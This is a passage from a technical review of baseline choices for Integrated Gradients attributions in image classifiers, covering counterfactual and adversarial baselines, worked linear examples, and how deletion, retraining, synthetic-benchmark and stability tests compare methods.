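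They respond by training the generator with the classifier. Geiger and colleagues also search with the classifier in their VAE version, but offer the diffusion version to guard against circularity. A generator that uses the classifier's gradients can learn to fool it, but one that ignores the classifier may leave in place the features the prediction depends on.

Geiger and colleagues checked their images for such faults by comparing them with real healthy images in the classifier's feature space. The VAE versions closed about 78 per cent of the gap between diseased and healthy images for brain scans and 60 per cent for manometry, but only 7 per cent for chest X-rays, where the heatmaps also improved least. This comparison can reveal a weak generator, but it can't rule out adversarial artefacts, because an adversarial example also moves the classifier's features towards the other class.

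In a second check, the average change per pixel was 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the diseased region as outside it. But if the region is small, most of the total change can still be outside it. For example, if the ratio is 2 and the region covers 2 per cent of the image, 96 per cent of the total change is outside.

### Plausible to people, faithful to the model

Doctors' outlines show where the disease is, but a classifier may rely on other parts of the image. Suppose that most patients with a collapsed lung in the training data already have a chest drain, and that the model's score is 2 for the collapsed lung plus 3 for the drain. If the baseline is a healthy version of the image that keeps the drain, Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to the lung and 0 to the drain. The heatmap then matches the doctor's outline but omits the drain, which contributes more to the score. A baseline with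 neither the collapsed lung nor the drain gives attributions of 2 and 3, which are more informative about the model but match the outline less well.

The first heatmap correctly shows what the lung adds when the tube is present, as defenders of counterfactual baselines can point out. But a user who suspects a shortcut needs to know what the tube adds, and a generator trained to produce convincing healthy patients won't necessarily remove the tube. The implanted tumours are better evidence for the method than the outlines are, because the tumour was the only deliberate difference between the classes.

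An earlier version of the medical study also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The baselines performed about equally on this test for both chest X-rays and brain scans. So although the brain heatmaps made with counterfactuals agreed better with the doctors, they were not clearly better at finding the pixels the classifier relied on.

### Questions without a natural contrast

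Generated baselines work best when the alternative is obvious and close to the input. All the images in the medical evaluation were diseased, and each has a fairly clear healthy version. Explaining why the model called a scan healthy is harder, because a tumour could be anywhere and of any size. Averaging over many diseased versions is possible, with the usual risk that attributions with opposite signs can cancel.

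Realism and closeness to the input conflict when the target class is very different from the input's class. No small, believable change turns a koala into toilet tissue, so the image a GAN generates can't resemble both the input and the target class.

Mamalakis and colleagues think classification needs no such contrasts because the classes already define the alternatives. They think a single baseline without information should suffice. That is reasonable for "why an apple?", asked with no alternative in mind, but it doesn't answer "why an apple and not an orange?", for the reason Shih and colleagues give. A radiologist choosing between two diagnoses is asking the second kind of question, so a realistic image of the other diagnosis is a better baseline for her, provided someone has checked that the classifier assigns the image to that diagnosis.

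## Does an adversarial baseline remove the choice?

Attack-based methods are supposed to spare users from choosing a baseline, as a doctor does when she compares a scan with a healthy version of it. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* calls the usual choice of baseline arbitrary and argues that an adversarial example removes the ambiguity because the model defines the example. Wang and colleagues consider it natural to say that Boundary-based IG frees users from selecting a baseline.

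Wang and colleagues support this with photographs of dogs. IG gave attribution to more of the dog's pixels when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and gave more attribution to the background when the baseline was the same colour as the dog. In one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, the model predicted "Labrador retriever". Which dog IG identified as more important to that prediction depended on whether the baseline was black or white. Boundary-based IG gave more attribution to the black dog, and they report that an experiment with part of the picture masked supported this result.

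The comparison varies IG's main setting but keeps the settings of Boundary-based IG fixed. Testing whether Boundary-based IG is less sensitive would also require varying its attack or distance limits and checking whether the heatmap changes.

### What the user still sets

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* defines an adversarial attack as a search for the input with the highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The distance can use several norms, such as the straight-line length of the change (ℓ2), the largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). So the user has to choose the norm and $\epsilon$, and the search adds further settings.

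| Setting | Published examples | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Three attacks in Boundary-based IG, ten in AttEXplore+ | Which altered image the search finds |
| Distance norm | ℓ2 in Boundary-based IG; sign steps, which suit ℓ∞, in Adversarial Gradient Integration | How the change spreads over the features |
| Step size | 0.05 in Adversarial Gradient Integration; 0.005 for one of the attacks in Boundary-based IG on CIFAR-10 | How far past the boundary the search can land |
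| Budget | 15 steps for Adversarial Gradient Integration, and 100 steps and a distance of up to 1.1 for Boundary-based IG, in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests of a standard model | Whether the search reaches another class |
| Stopping rule | The first image in the target class, or a fixed number of steps | How much of the search contributes |
| Adversarial classes | Up to 20 drawn at random, or whichever class comes first | Which comparison the heatmap shows |
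| Random seed | Determines the false classes, any added noise and sometimes the starting point | Which of several possible results the user sees |

The budget, which the researchers choose, can strongly affect whether a picture's baseline lies in another class. With a largest distance limit of 1.1, Wang and colleagues' attacks on the standard model failed for more than a quarter of the ImageNet pictures. For their robust models they allowed distances of up to 6, and they attribute the higher success rates, about 99 per cent on two of the three models, to these larger limits.

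The seed can matter just as much when there are few adversarial classes. In the earlier three-class example, all the credit goes to the first feature if the search is towards class A, and to the second if it is towards class B. If a user draws one false class at random, the seed determines which of these opposite explanations they get.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, the most direct study of these settings, compares ten attacks on ImageNet classifiers and varies the permitted change, the noise level and the amount of randomness. Heatmap scores differed between attacks, so the baseline depends on the attack as well as the model. A suitable amount of randomness also improved the scores. The final version, AttEXplore++, scored 7.57 per cent better on average than the original AttEXplore, mainly because it used different attacks. The researchers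 picked the attack by its insertion and deletion scores, much as other users pick a baseline by cross-validation. Average scores don't measure how much the heatmap of a particular picture would change with another attack.

An adversarial baseline removes part of the choice. Someone who uses a black baseline has to decide what an absent pixel looks like, and choosing black understates the importance of dark objects. An attack doesn't require that decision, and none of its settings favours one colour over another by design. Instead, the user has to decide that the explanation should be about what changes the prediction, and choose how to search for that change and measure it.

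These decisions are harder to communicate than a fixed baseline. Higgs and colleagues see an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked. Most readers can picture the baseline when a caption reads "compared with a black image", but few can picture the image that an attack reached after 100 steps. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report them with every heatmap, and they propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. For an adversarial baseline, a full report would need the search settings, the class the search reached and the model's score at the baseline.

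### One linear model, four baselines

A linear model shows how much the choice of norm alone can change the attributions. The following figures are a worked example, not a published result. Let the score be $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the decision boundary be $f = 0$, and the input be (1, 3), which has a score of 6. The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the path does not affect the attributions. Each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its input and baseline values.

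| Baseline | Rule | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Fixed at zero | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | Nearest boundary point in ℓ∞ | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| (−0.8, 2.4) | Nearest boundary point in ℓ2 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 90% |
| (−1, 3) | Nearest boundary point in ℓ1 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

All four baselines are on the boundary, and each pair of attributions sums to 6. Three of the baselines are "the closest input with another prediction", apart from the infinitesimal step needed to cross the boundary. Depending on which of these three is used, the second feature's attribution is a quarter of the score, a tenth of it or zero.

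The general formulas are easy to derive. Let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and let the score at the input be $s > 0$. In ℓ2, the shortest way to the boundary runs along $w$, so the baseline is $x' = x - s\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Multiplying each weight by the distance its feature moves gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = s\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

In ℓ∞, the best strategy is to move every feature by the same amount $t$ in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by $t\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Setting this equal to $s$ gives $t = s/\|w\|_1$, and therefore

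$$\mathrm{IG}_i = s\,\frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

These formulas depend on the input only through its total score $s$, so every input on the positive side of the boundary gets the same shares. For example, the input (3, −3) also scores 6, so the ℓ2 baseline again gives (5.4, 0.6), even though the second feature is now negative. A zero baseline gives (9, −3), which shows that the second feature lowered the score.

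The nearest boundary point also depends on the units. Suppose the second feature is a length in millimetres and someone converts it to centimetres. The input becomes (1, 0.3), and the same score is now $3x_1 + 10x_2$. With the nearest point in ℓ2 as the baseline, the attributions change from (5.4, 0.6) to about (0.5, 5.5), so the ranking reverses. With a zero baseline, they stay at (3, 3). IG's affine scale invariance does not prevent this reversal, because it holds only if the baseline stays the same physical input, and the search finds a different one after the conversion. Pixels mostly share a unit, so this is a smaller problem for photographs than for a table with columns for age, income and blood pressure.

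### The boundary's normal as the explanation

Giving every input the same shares need not count against boundary baselines if, as Wang and colleagues hold, only the boundary's normal explains a linear classifier faithfully. The classifier applies one rule to every input, so on this view the explanation should not vary either. A zero baseline is an arbitrary choice, and moving it along the boundary would change the attributions without changing the classifier.

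This is a good argument for reporting the normal, but a weaker one for Boundary-based IG. The normal in the example is (3, 1), a split of 75 to 25. With the ℓ2 baseline, IG gives 90 to 10, because it multiplies each component of the normal by a difference proportional to that component. The ℓ∞ baseline reproduces the normal's proportions when the weights are positive, but Wang and colleagues define the closest adversarial example with the ℓ2 norm. They also point out that for a linear model, the plain gradient recovers the normal for any input, as does the integral in IG before multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. A user can therefore get the normal of a linear classifier without an attack or a baseline.

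The normal also describes the classifier rather than the individual case. The weights of a bank's model show how it separates good applicants from bad ones. But an applicant who wants to know which of her own figures helped her needs a comparison with other figures, because the normal is the same for every applicant.

### Linearity fails, completeness survives

A baseline that depends on the model breaks linearity: the attributions for a sum of two models need no longer be the sums of their separate attributions. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ again, and add a second model, $g = x_1 + 3x_2$. Their sum is $4x_1 + 4x_2$. At the input (1, 3), the attributions are:

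| Model | Score | Zero baseline | Nearest boundary point in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 6 | (3, 3) | (5.4, 0.6) |
| $g$ | 10 | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |
| Sum of the two rows above | 16 | (4, 12) | (6.4, 9.6) |
| $f + g$, explained directly | 16 | (4, 12) | (8, 8) |

With a zero baseline, the last two rows agree. With the boundary baseline, the separate explanations add up to (6.4, 9.6), which makes the second feature more important, but explaining the combined model directly gives (8, 8), which makes the two features equally important. The models $f$, $g$ and $f + g$ have different boundaries, so the search finds a different baseline for each, and the three explanations are not measured from the same point.

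Both results for the combined model sum to 16, so completeness survives, as it does for any path method.

The axiomatic results in favour of IG therefore don't carry over automatically. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path method by a function of the input, the baseline and the position along the path, but not the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* introduces the name "adaptive path methods" for methods whose path also depends on the model. The paper shows that its method satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, but leaves additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, for further study.

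Losing linearity matters more for some uses than for others. It is awkward for an ensemble, a group of models whose scores developers average, because they can no longer explain the ensemble by averaging its members' explanations. A user who explains a single classifier may never notice. But linearity is one of the axioms researchers cite to justify IG, so a method without it needs another justification.

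### Artefacts of the attack

Before any of these methods existed, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a baseline made by altering a picture of a microscope to score zero for "elephant" could leave artefacts in the attributions. They wanted the attributions to show only features of the input.

Attack-based methods differ from this example because they alter the elephant picture itself, so no outline of a microscope can appear in the heatmap. But the pattern the attack adds is now the only difference between the baseline and the input, so it makes up the whole comparison rather than contaminating part of it.

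Some of that pattern comes from the model and some from the search. Projected gradient descent, for example, often starts from a random point near the input. In the linear model, a search with sign steps that starts at the input, (1, 3), leads to IG attributions of (4.5, 1.5). If the search starts at (1.4, 2.7) instead, it reaches the boundary at (−0.325, 0.975), and IG from there gives about (4.0, 2.0). A start at (0.6, 3.3) leads to (−0.675, 2.025) and gives about (5.0, 1.0). The model is the same in all three cases, so the differences are artefacts of the kind the warning describes.

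Restarting the search and averaging the results can help. The two random starts lie on opposite sides of the input, so their results average to (4.5, 1.5) again. But in a deep network, different starts may lead to different parts of the boundary or even to different classes, so averaging would mix several comparisons as well as removing noise.

### Adversarial regions on the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* finds a related problem in ordinary IG, which involves no attack. IG's heatmaps often contain specks far from the object, and the paper's abstract on Google's research site attributes them to "adversarial examples" along the integration path. The conference paper explains that a point on the straight line can be close to some images with very low scores and others with very high scores. The line doesn't pass through these images, but their presence means that the gradient at that point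 is large.

Most of such a gradient points away from the path. Suppose three pixels all brighten by the same small amount d, and the gradient is (10, −10, 1). The output rises by only d, but the pixels receive attributions of 10d, −10d and d. Completeness holds, but the heatmap highlights two pixels whose effects cancel. The researchers found that the gradient's length could exceed the rate of change along the path by an order of magnitude. The irrelevant parts can accumulate over the whole path because gradients at different points tend to be correlated.

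Guided IG therefore keeps the baseline but changes the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their input values and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards the input. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have become smaller. The path ends when every pixel has reached its input value.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* tests whether this reduces noise by using closed paths. Each path goes from an image through two random points and back, and the researchers add up the attributions from its three segments. The output is the same at the start and the end, so the total across all pixels must be zero. They argue that each pixel's correct attribution is also zero, because every closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 such paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's on three classifiers.

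This is fairly direct evidence that the straight line accumulates attributions unrelated to changes in output. But the test treats the average over all paths as the truth, and someone who favors one particular path need not accept that. A method that simply produced smaller attributions everywhere would also have a smaller error.

Guided IG adds a new setting. The path can stray far from the straight line, so the user may divide the line into segments and force the path through the points between them, called anchors. On photographs of the retina with a black baseline, the agreement between heatmaps and experts' annotations was 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With 20 anchors, replacing the black baseline with two random ones lowered the agreement only to 0.792, so for this model the number of anchors mattered more than that change of baseline.

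### Noise, or part of how the model decides?

Guided IG avoids the regions that attack-based methods search for. Its researchers regard sharp gradients there as anomalies. These gradients can also be seen as part of the model, in which case an explanation that avoids them makes the model look more sensible than it is. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* acknowledges that scattered, noisy pixels may reflect the true behaviour of the gradients, which fluctuate more sharply as networks get deeper.

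Research on adversarial examples strengthens this reply. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that standard classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that a small, invisible change can reverse. If a classifier uses such a pattern to recognise an elephant, a heatmap that shows only the ears and trunk leaves out part of the reason. A user deciding whether the classifier is safe to deploy would want to see the pattern.

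The reply works better for some baselines than for others. With a black baseline, the midpoint of the path is a dimmed copy of the photograph, and the classifier's training data may not have included images like it. The classifier's sharp gradients there are real, but they are weak evidence of how it treated the photograph at full brightness. An adversarial example just across the decision boundary is much closer to the input, so the gradients along that path are more likely to be relevant.

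Even so, a pattern that can change a prediction may not be what produced it. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph an elephant score of 6, based entirely on the animal's shape, and adding a faint texture that the photograph lacks would lower the score by 7. An attack would add the texture and change the prediction. The attributions would then go to the pixels where the texture was added, and none would go to the elephant's shape, which the attack left unchanged. These attributions correctly show what would change the prediction, but they are misleading about what the classifier recognised. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* similarly says that Adversarial Gradient Integration may concentrate too much on small perturbations and neglect critical features of normal inputs.

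### Standard and robust models

If irregular gradients cause much of the disagreement between baselines, the choice of baseline should matter less in a model with smoother gradients. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a standard ResNet-50 classifier and three robust versions. One robust version was trained to resist image changes of up to 3.0 in ℓ2 distance, and the other two to resist changes of up to 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel value. For each photograph, they measured the ℓ2 distance between the attributions from IG with a black baseline and those from a boundary-based method.

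| Model | IG against Boundary-based IG | IG against Adversarial Gradient Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| Robust, ℓ2 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance between IG and Boundary-based IG fell from about 31 to under 3. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for a robust model, ordinary IG gives effectively the same explanations as Boundary-based IG with much less computation.

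The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't mention rescaling the attributions before comparing them. A robust model's score changes less when the pixels change, so its gradients are likely to be smaller, and smaller attributions are closer together even if they rank the features just as differently. In the linear example, the distance between (3, 3) and (5.4, 0.6) is 3.4. Multiplying the model's score by 0.04 reduces the distance to 0.14, a 25-fold drop like the one from 17.07 to 0.69, but every prediction stays the same and the two baselines still give splits of 50 to 50 and 90 to 10.

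*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which presents a way to train models to have more plausible counterfactuals, faces the same difficulty because IG's attributions have no fixed range. The paper standardises the attributions across features before comparing conventionally trained models with models trained with its method. Wang and colleagues could have done the same, or compared only the directions of the two sets of attributions.

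Another of their measures, the positive share of the attribution inside a box drawn around the object, doesn't depend on scale. On the standard model, this share was 0.51 for IG and 0.87 for Boundary-based IG. On the robust model with the smallest distance, it was 0.65 and 0.92. The gap narrowed from 0.36 to 0.27, a much smaller change than the 25-fold drop, and the explanations were not effectively identical. About a third of IG's attribution inside the box was still negative, against 8 per cent for Boundary-based IG.

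In the terms of *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, robust training makes the accumulated gradients more alike along different paths, but the distance each feature moves still depends on the baseline. This helps to explain why a gap remains. Even in the linear model, where the gradients are identical everywhere, the first feature's attribution in the example ranges from 3 to 6 depending on the baseline.

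Robust training can also reduce the disagreement by leaving fewer features with nonzero attribution. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to shrink the weights of features weakly related to the label. In a one-layer network, a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution from every baseline. If training removed the second feature from the example, leaving $f = 3x_1$, all four rules would give (3, 0).

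The choice of baseline probably matters most for standard image classifiers, which have irregular gradients and use many weak features. It still matters for a robust model in which several features have substantial weights. When two baselines give different heatmaps, a user can find out why by comparing the average gradients before they are multiplied by the differences between the input and each baseline. If the gradients agree, as in a linear model, the disagreement comes entirely from those differences, and using a smoother model won't remove it.

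## What the tests of reliability show

Comparing gradients can explain why two baselines give different heatmaps, but it can't show which heatmap to trust. Researchers use other tests for that, though each measures something narrower than whether the attributions are correct.

### The fill value is also a baseline

A deletion test replaces pixels with a fill value, such as black or a blurred copy of the picture, starting with the pixel that has the highest attribution. Suppose a model's score for a class is $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels, so a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel both raise the score. The input (0.7, 0.1) scores 0.6. IG with a black baseline gives attributions of 0.7 and −0.1, so the test replaces the first pixel before the second. With a white baseline, IG gives −0.3 and 0.9, so the order is reversed.

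With a black fill, removing the first pixel lowers the score to −0.1, while removing the second raises it to 0.7. With a white fill, removing the first pixel raises the score to 0.9, and removing the second lowers it to −0.3. Either way, the score is 0 once both pixels are gone. The deletion scores, where lower is better, are:

| Explanation | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.10 | 0.60 |
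| IG, white baseline | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Each baseline performs best when the test replaces pixels with that baseline's colour. In any linear model, replacing a pixel with its baseline value lowers the model's score by exactly that pixel's IG attribution, so IG with the matching baseline always ranks the pixels in the best order for the test. Deep networks aren't linear, but the bias towards the matching baseline is likely to remain to some degree.

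Adversarial baselines don't get the advantage of matching the deletion test's fill, which is usually black, an average colour or a blur. Adversarial Gradient Integration explains the difference between a photograph and an adversarial example, whereas a deletion test with a blurred fill measures the effect of losing detail. A poor score could therefore mean that the heatmap is wrong, or only that the test makes a different comparison.

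In their insertion test, Martino and Tschiatschek blur the image by averaging over a window about a tenth as wide as the image. They then rescale the model's confidence so that the blurred picture counts as 0 and the original as 1. If the model is 20 per cent confident on the blurred picture and 90 per cent on the original, a confidence of 55 per cent counts as 0.5. They also rank pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. A pixel that counts strongly against the class therefore returns early and lowers the curve, even if the method correctly gave it a negative attribution.

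### Boxes, retraining, random weights and artificial birds

Overlap with a box or outline shows whether the attributions fall on the object, which the model may or may not have used. Overlap scores can differ widely from deletion scores, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) found in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They tested Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which follows the same path as IG but divides each step's change in output in proportion to the squared gradients. On the classifier ResNet101, IDGI had the best insertion and deletion scores of six methods and the worst overlap with the object's outline. Its overlap, the area shared by the heatmap and the outline divided by the total area they cover, was 0.021, against 0.078 for IG.

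Pixel accuracy, another overlap measure, was nearly the same for the two methods, at 0.632 and 0.640. It counts every unmarked background pixel as correct, so even a blank heatmap scores high.

Myana and colleagues also modified their own method, Entropy-Regularized IG, by multiplying its weights by the sign of each pixel's gradient and changing nothing else. On ResNet101, the overlap rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and the deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.700. Among the search-based methods, MFABA rarely gives a pixel a negative attribution and AttEXplore never does. If the treatment of signs alone can change the scores this much, any lead these methods have over IG could come from that rather than from the adversarial baseline.

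Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. It deals with the bias that DiffID is meant to cancel, which arises because pictures with missing pixels are unlike those the network was trained on. The tester erases the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how far accuracy falls. This shows whether the erased pixels carried information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, but not whether the original network used them. Suppose two pixels are always identical and the original network relies only on the first. A correct explanation points to the first pixel, but after it is erased the new network can learn from the second, so accuracy stays the same and the explanation seems worthless. The test is especially unsuitable for adversarial baselines, because an attack may exploit a quirk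 of one network that the retrained network doesn't share.

Methods that search for the baseline can pass Pan and colleagues' randomisation checks more easily than methods that don't. Randomising the model's weights changes the baseline that the search finds, so the heatmap will almost certainly change. If the search has a random element, the heatmap also changes between two runs on the same model. A useful control would compare the change after randomisation with the change between reruns.

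Synthetic data comes closest to providing a known answer. Myana and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. Its single-deletion score compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with how far the model's logit falls when each part is removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement. On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.590, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.18. Blur IG scored 0.440, a slight negative correlation.

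Yet Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores of the eleven methods that Martino and Tschiatschek compared on a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Their test also removed pixels by blurring. The two networks were trained on different data, so the fill value may not fully explain the difference in results. But a method's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

Knowing how a FunnyBirds picture was built doesn't reveal which parts the model relies on, although the single-deletion score addresses this by measuring the model's response. The benchmark also scores whole parts, so a heatmap can rank the beak and wings correctly and still be wrong about the pixels within them. None of the six methods in this experiment used an adversarial baseline.

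### The same methods in different papers

The table shows results for three search-based methods. In cells with two numbers, the first is the insertion score (higher is better) and the second is the deletion score (lower is better).

| Developers of … ran the test | Model | Images | Measure | IG | Adversarial Gradient Integration | Boundary-based IG | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | InceptionV3 | 1,000, ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.294 / 0.032 | 0.561 / 0.048 | – | – |
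| Adversarial Gradient Integration | ResNet152 | 1,000, ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.262 / 0.030 | 0.503 / 0.060 | – | – |
| FRInGe | InceptionV3 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.647 / 0.271 | 0.573 / 0.321 | – | 0.596 / 0.289 |
| FRInGe | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.415 / 0.178 | 0.347 / 0.212 | – | 0.369 / 0.179 |
| FRInGe | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.481 / 0.226 | 0.423 / 0.257 | – | 0.424 / 0.233 |
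| FRInGe | ResNet101 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.570 / 0.278 | 0.511 / 0.315 | – | 0.505 / 0.300 |
| FRInGe | ResNet152 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.587 / 0.324 | 0.538 / 0.358 | – | 0.539 / 0.343 |
| FRInGe | VGG-19 | ImageNet | Insertion / deletion | 0.450 / 0.170 | 0.448 / 0.192 | – | 0.419 / 0.159 |
| Boundary-based IG | ResNet-50 | 1,500, ImageNet | Positive share inside box (higher is better) | 0.51 | – | 0.87 | – |
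| Healthy-image baselines | Tumour classifier | 277 brain scans | Share outside outline (lower is better) | 0.65 | – | – | 0.91 |

The two papers' insertion results contradict each other. In the 2021 paper, Adversarial Gradient Integration scored nearly twice as high as IG on InceptionV3 and ResNet152. In the FRInGe comparison, it scored below IG on all six architectures, including those two, although the scores on VGG-19 were close. IG did better on deletion for every network in both papers.

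Martino and Tschiatschek rescaled the confidence, so the absolute scores aren't comparable, but rescaling doesn't explain why the order changed. The fill value, the treatment of signs and the number of false classes could each have contributed. Someone would have to vary them one at a time to find the cause.

IG² also did better in its developers' tests than in other people's. Zhuo and Ge report that it outperforms earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits, faces, text questions and maps of faults in silicon wafers. In the FRInGe comparison, its insertion score was below IG's on all six networks. Its deletion score was better than Adversarial Gradient Integration's on all six, but the two methods' insertion scores were close on most networks, and neither was consistently ahead.

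IG² did better on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. At each stage, the insertion score is the share of confidence recovered minus the gap between that share and the share of attribution restored. If a tenth of the pixels restores 80 per cent of the confidence but holds 50 per cent of the attribution, the score at that point is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The deletion version adds the gap instead, because lower scores are better there. On all six networks, IG² beat IG on the deletion version, and Adversarial Gradient Integration lost to IG on both versions.

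IG² produced the most concentrated heatmaps, and those from Adversarial Gradient Integration were among the most diffuse. This is consistent with their search steps, since Adversarial Gradient Integration uses only the sign of the search gradient and IG² also uses its size.

Both methods beat IG on infidelity, but this may not count in their favour. The test adds small random noise to the picture and compares the change in the model's score with the change that the attributions predict. A heatmap of zeros would predict no change, so its infidelity would equal the average squared change in score. On ResNet-18, the two methods had an infidelity between 0.057 and 0.058, as did SmoothGrad and FRInGe. Such close agreement between very different heatmaps suggests that the attributions from all four were too small to predict anything, and that their infidelity was near that of a heatmap of zeros.

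Every comparison in the table comes from researchers who were introducing a method or baseline of their own. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on some of the images they later used for testing, which favours FRInGe. But they had no stake in whether IG or Adversarial Gradient Integration scored higher, so their ranking of those two deserves some weight. The comparison showing a gain of AttEXplore++ over AttEXplore is less independent, since overlapping teams developed both.

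In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared five existing heatmap methods and had none of their own to promote. They tested IG only with fixed baselines, so their experiments can't show how the search-based methods rank.

### When the picture changes slightly

An explanation is hard to trust if an invisible change to the picture rearranges it while the prediction stays the same. Myana and colleagues designed Entropy-Regularized IG to prevent this. It follows the straight line from a black baseline and divides each step's change in output among the pixels with the weights

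$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and the temperature $\tau$ is usually 3. The weights sum to 1, so completeness holds. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, which limits how much a sudden jump in one gradient can affect the heatmap. Their theorem bounds the part of the change that comes from shifting weights, and this bound falls in proportion to $1/\tau$.

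The stability tests used 100 ImageNet pictures, with 50 random changes to each. The simplest measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest distance between the original heatmap and a changed one. On ResNet101 it was 0.687 for IG and 0.000086 for Entropy-Regularized IG, a ratio of about 8,000. But heatmaps with smaller values get smaller distances. Relative input stability corrects for this by dividing the percentage change in the heatmap by the percentage change in the picture. On this measure IG scored 30.3 and Entropy-Regularized IG 1.07, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 28.

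The correction can reverse the ranking of methods. On a vision transformer trained on pet photographs, Entropy-Regularized IG had the best maximum sensitivity of six methods but the worst relative input stability, scoring 26.0 compared with 10.2 for IG.

These measures also don't detect when a method becomes more stable by giving attribution to features the model ignores. Suppose a model's score is $x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), IG gives attributions of 1 and 0. Entropy-Regularized IG with a temperature of 3 gives about 0.58 and 0.42, because a gradient of zero still gets a positive weight. This breaks the dummy axiom, which requires an ignored feature to get zero attribution. As the temperature rises, both attributions approach 0.5 whatever the gradients are, so the heatmap becomes very stable but no longer shows which pixel mattered. Myana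 and colleagues acknowledge that high temperatures blur the distinction between informative and uninformative features, and they chose 3 as a compromise.

Random changes may miss the most damaging directions, so the researchers added an adversarial test. It searches for a change to the picture that maximizes the angle between the new heatmap and the original without changing the predicted class. The search takes 100 sign steps from each of three random starts and can change each input value by at most 0.1. Because the heatmap already consists of gradients, differentiating it requires second derivatives. A ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the researchers replaced ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search. They then measured the heatmap's change on the original network.

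The table gives the relative measure under random and adversarial changes. Lower is more stable.

| Model | IG, random | IG, adversarial | IDGI, random | IDGI, adversarial | Entropy-Regularized IG, random | Entropy-Regularized IG, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 2.20 | 11.1 |
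| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 13.4 | 65.7 | 1.60 | 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 62.0 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

Entropy-Regularized IG remains the most stable method on all six networks under attack, but the size of its advantage changes. On EfficientNet, its advantage over IG falls from a factor of about 15 to under 5. Myana and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage carries over unchanged is therefore true only of the ranking. IDGI was more stable than IG under random changes on every network, but the two are about equal overall under attack.

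The adversarial figures aren't true worst cases either, because a search may fail to find the most damaging change. On EVA-02, IG scored much better under attack than under random changes, which suggests the search missed some damaging changes.

The adversarial test covers only these three methods. Myana and colleagues left out Blur IG because it takes a lot of computation. They left out Guided IG because it makes yes-or-no choices about which pixels to move, so its heatmap can change abruptly as the picture changes, and gradient ascent doesn't work. Most adversarial baselines would have the same problem as Guided IG. Adversarial Gradient Integration uses the sign of each gradient and stops when a new class scores highest, and Boundary-based IG picks the closest result from several attacks. Testing them would require random changes or a search that doesn't use gradients.

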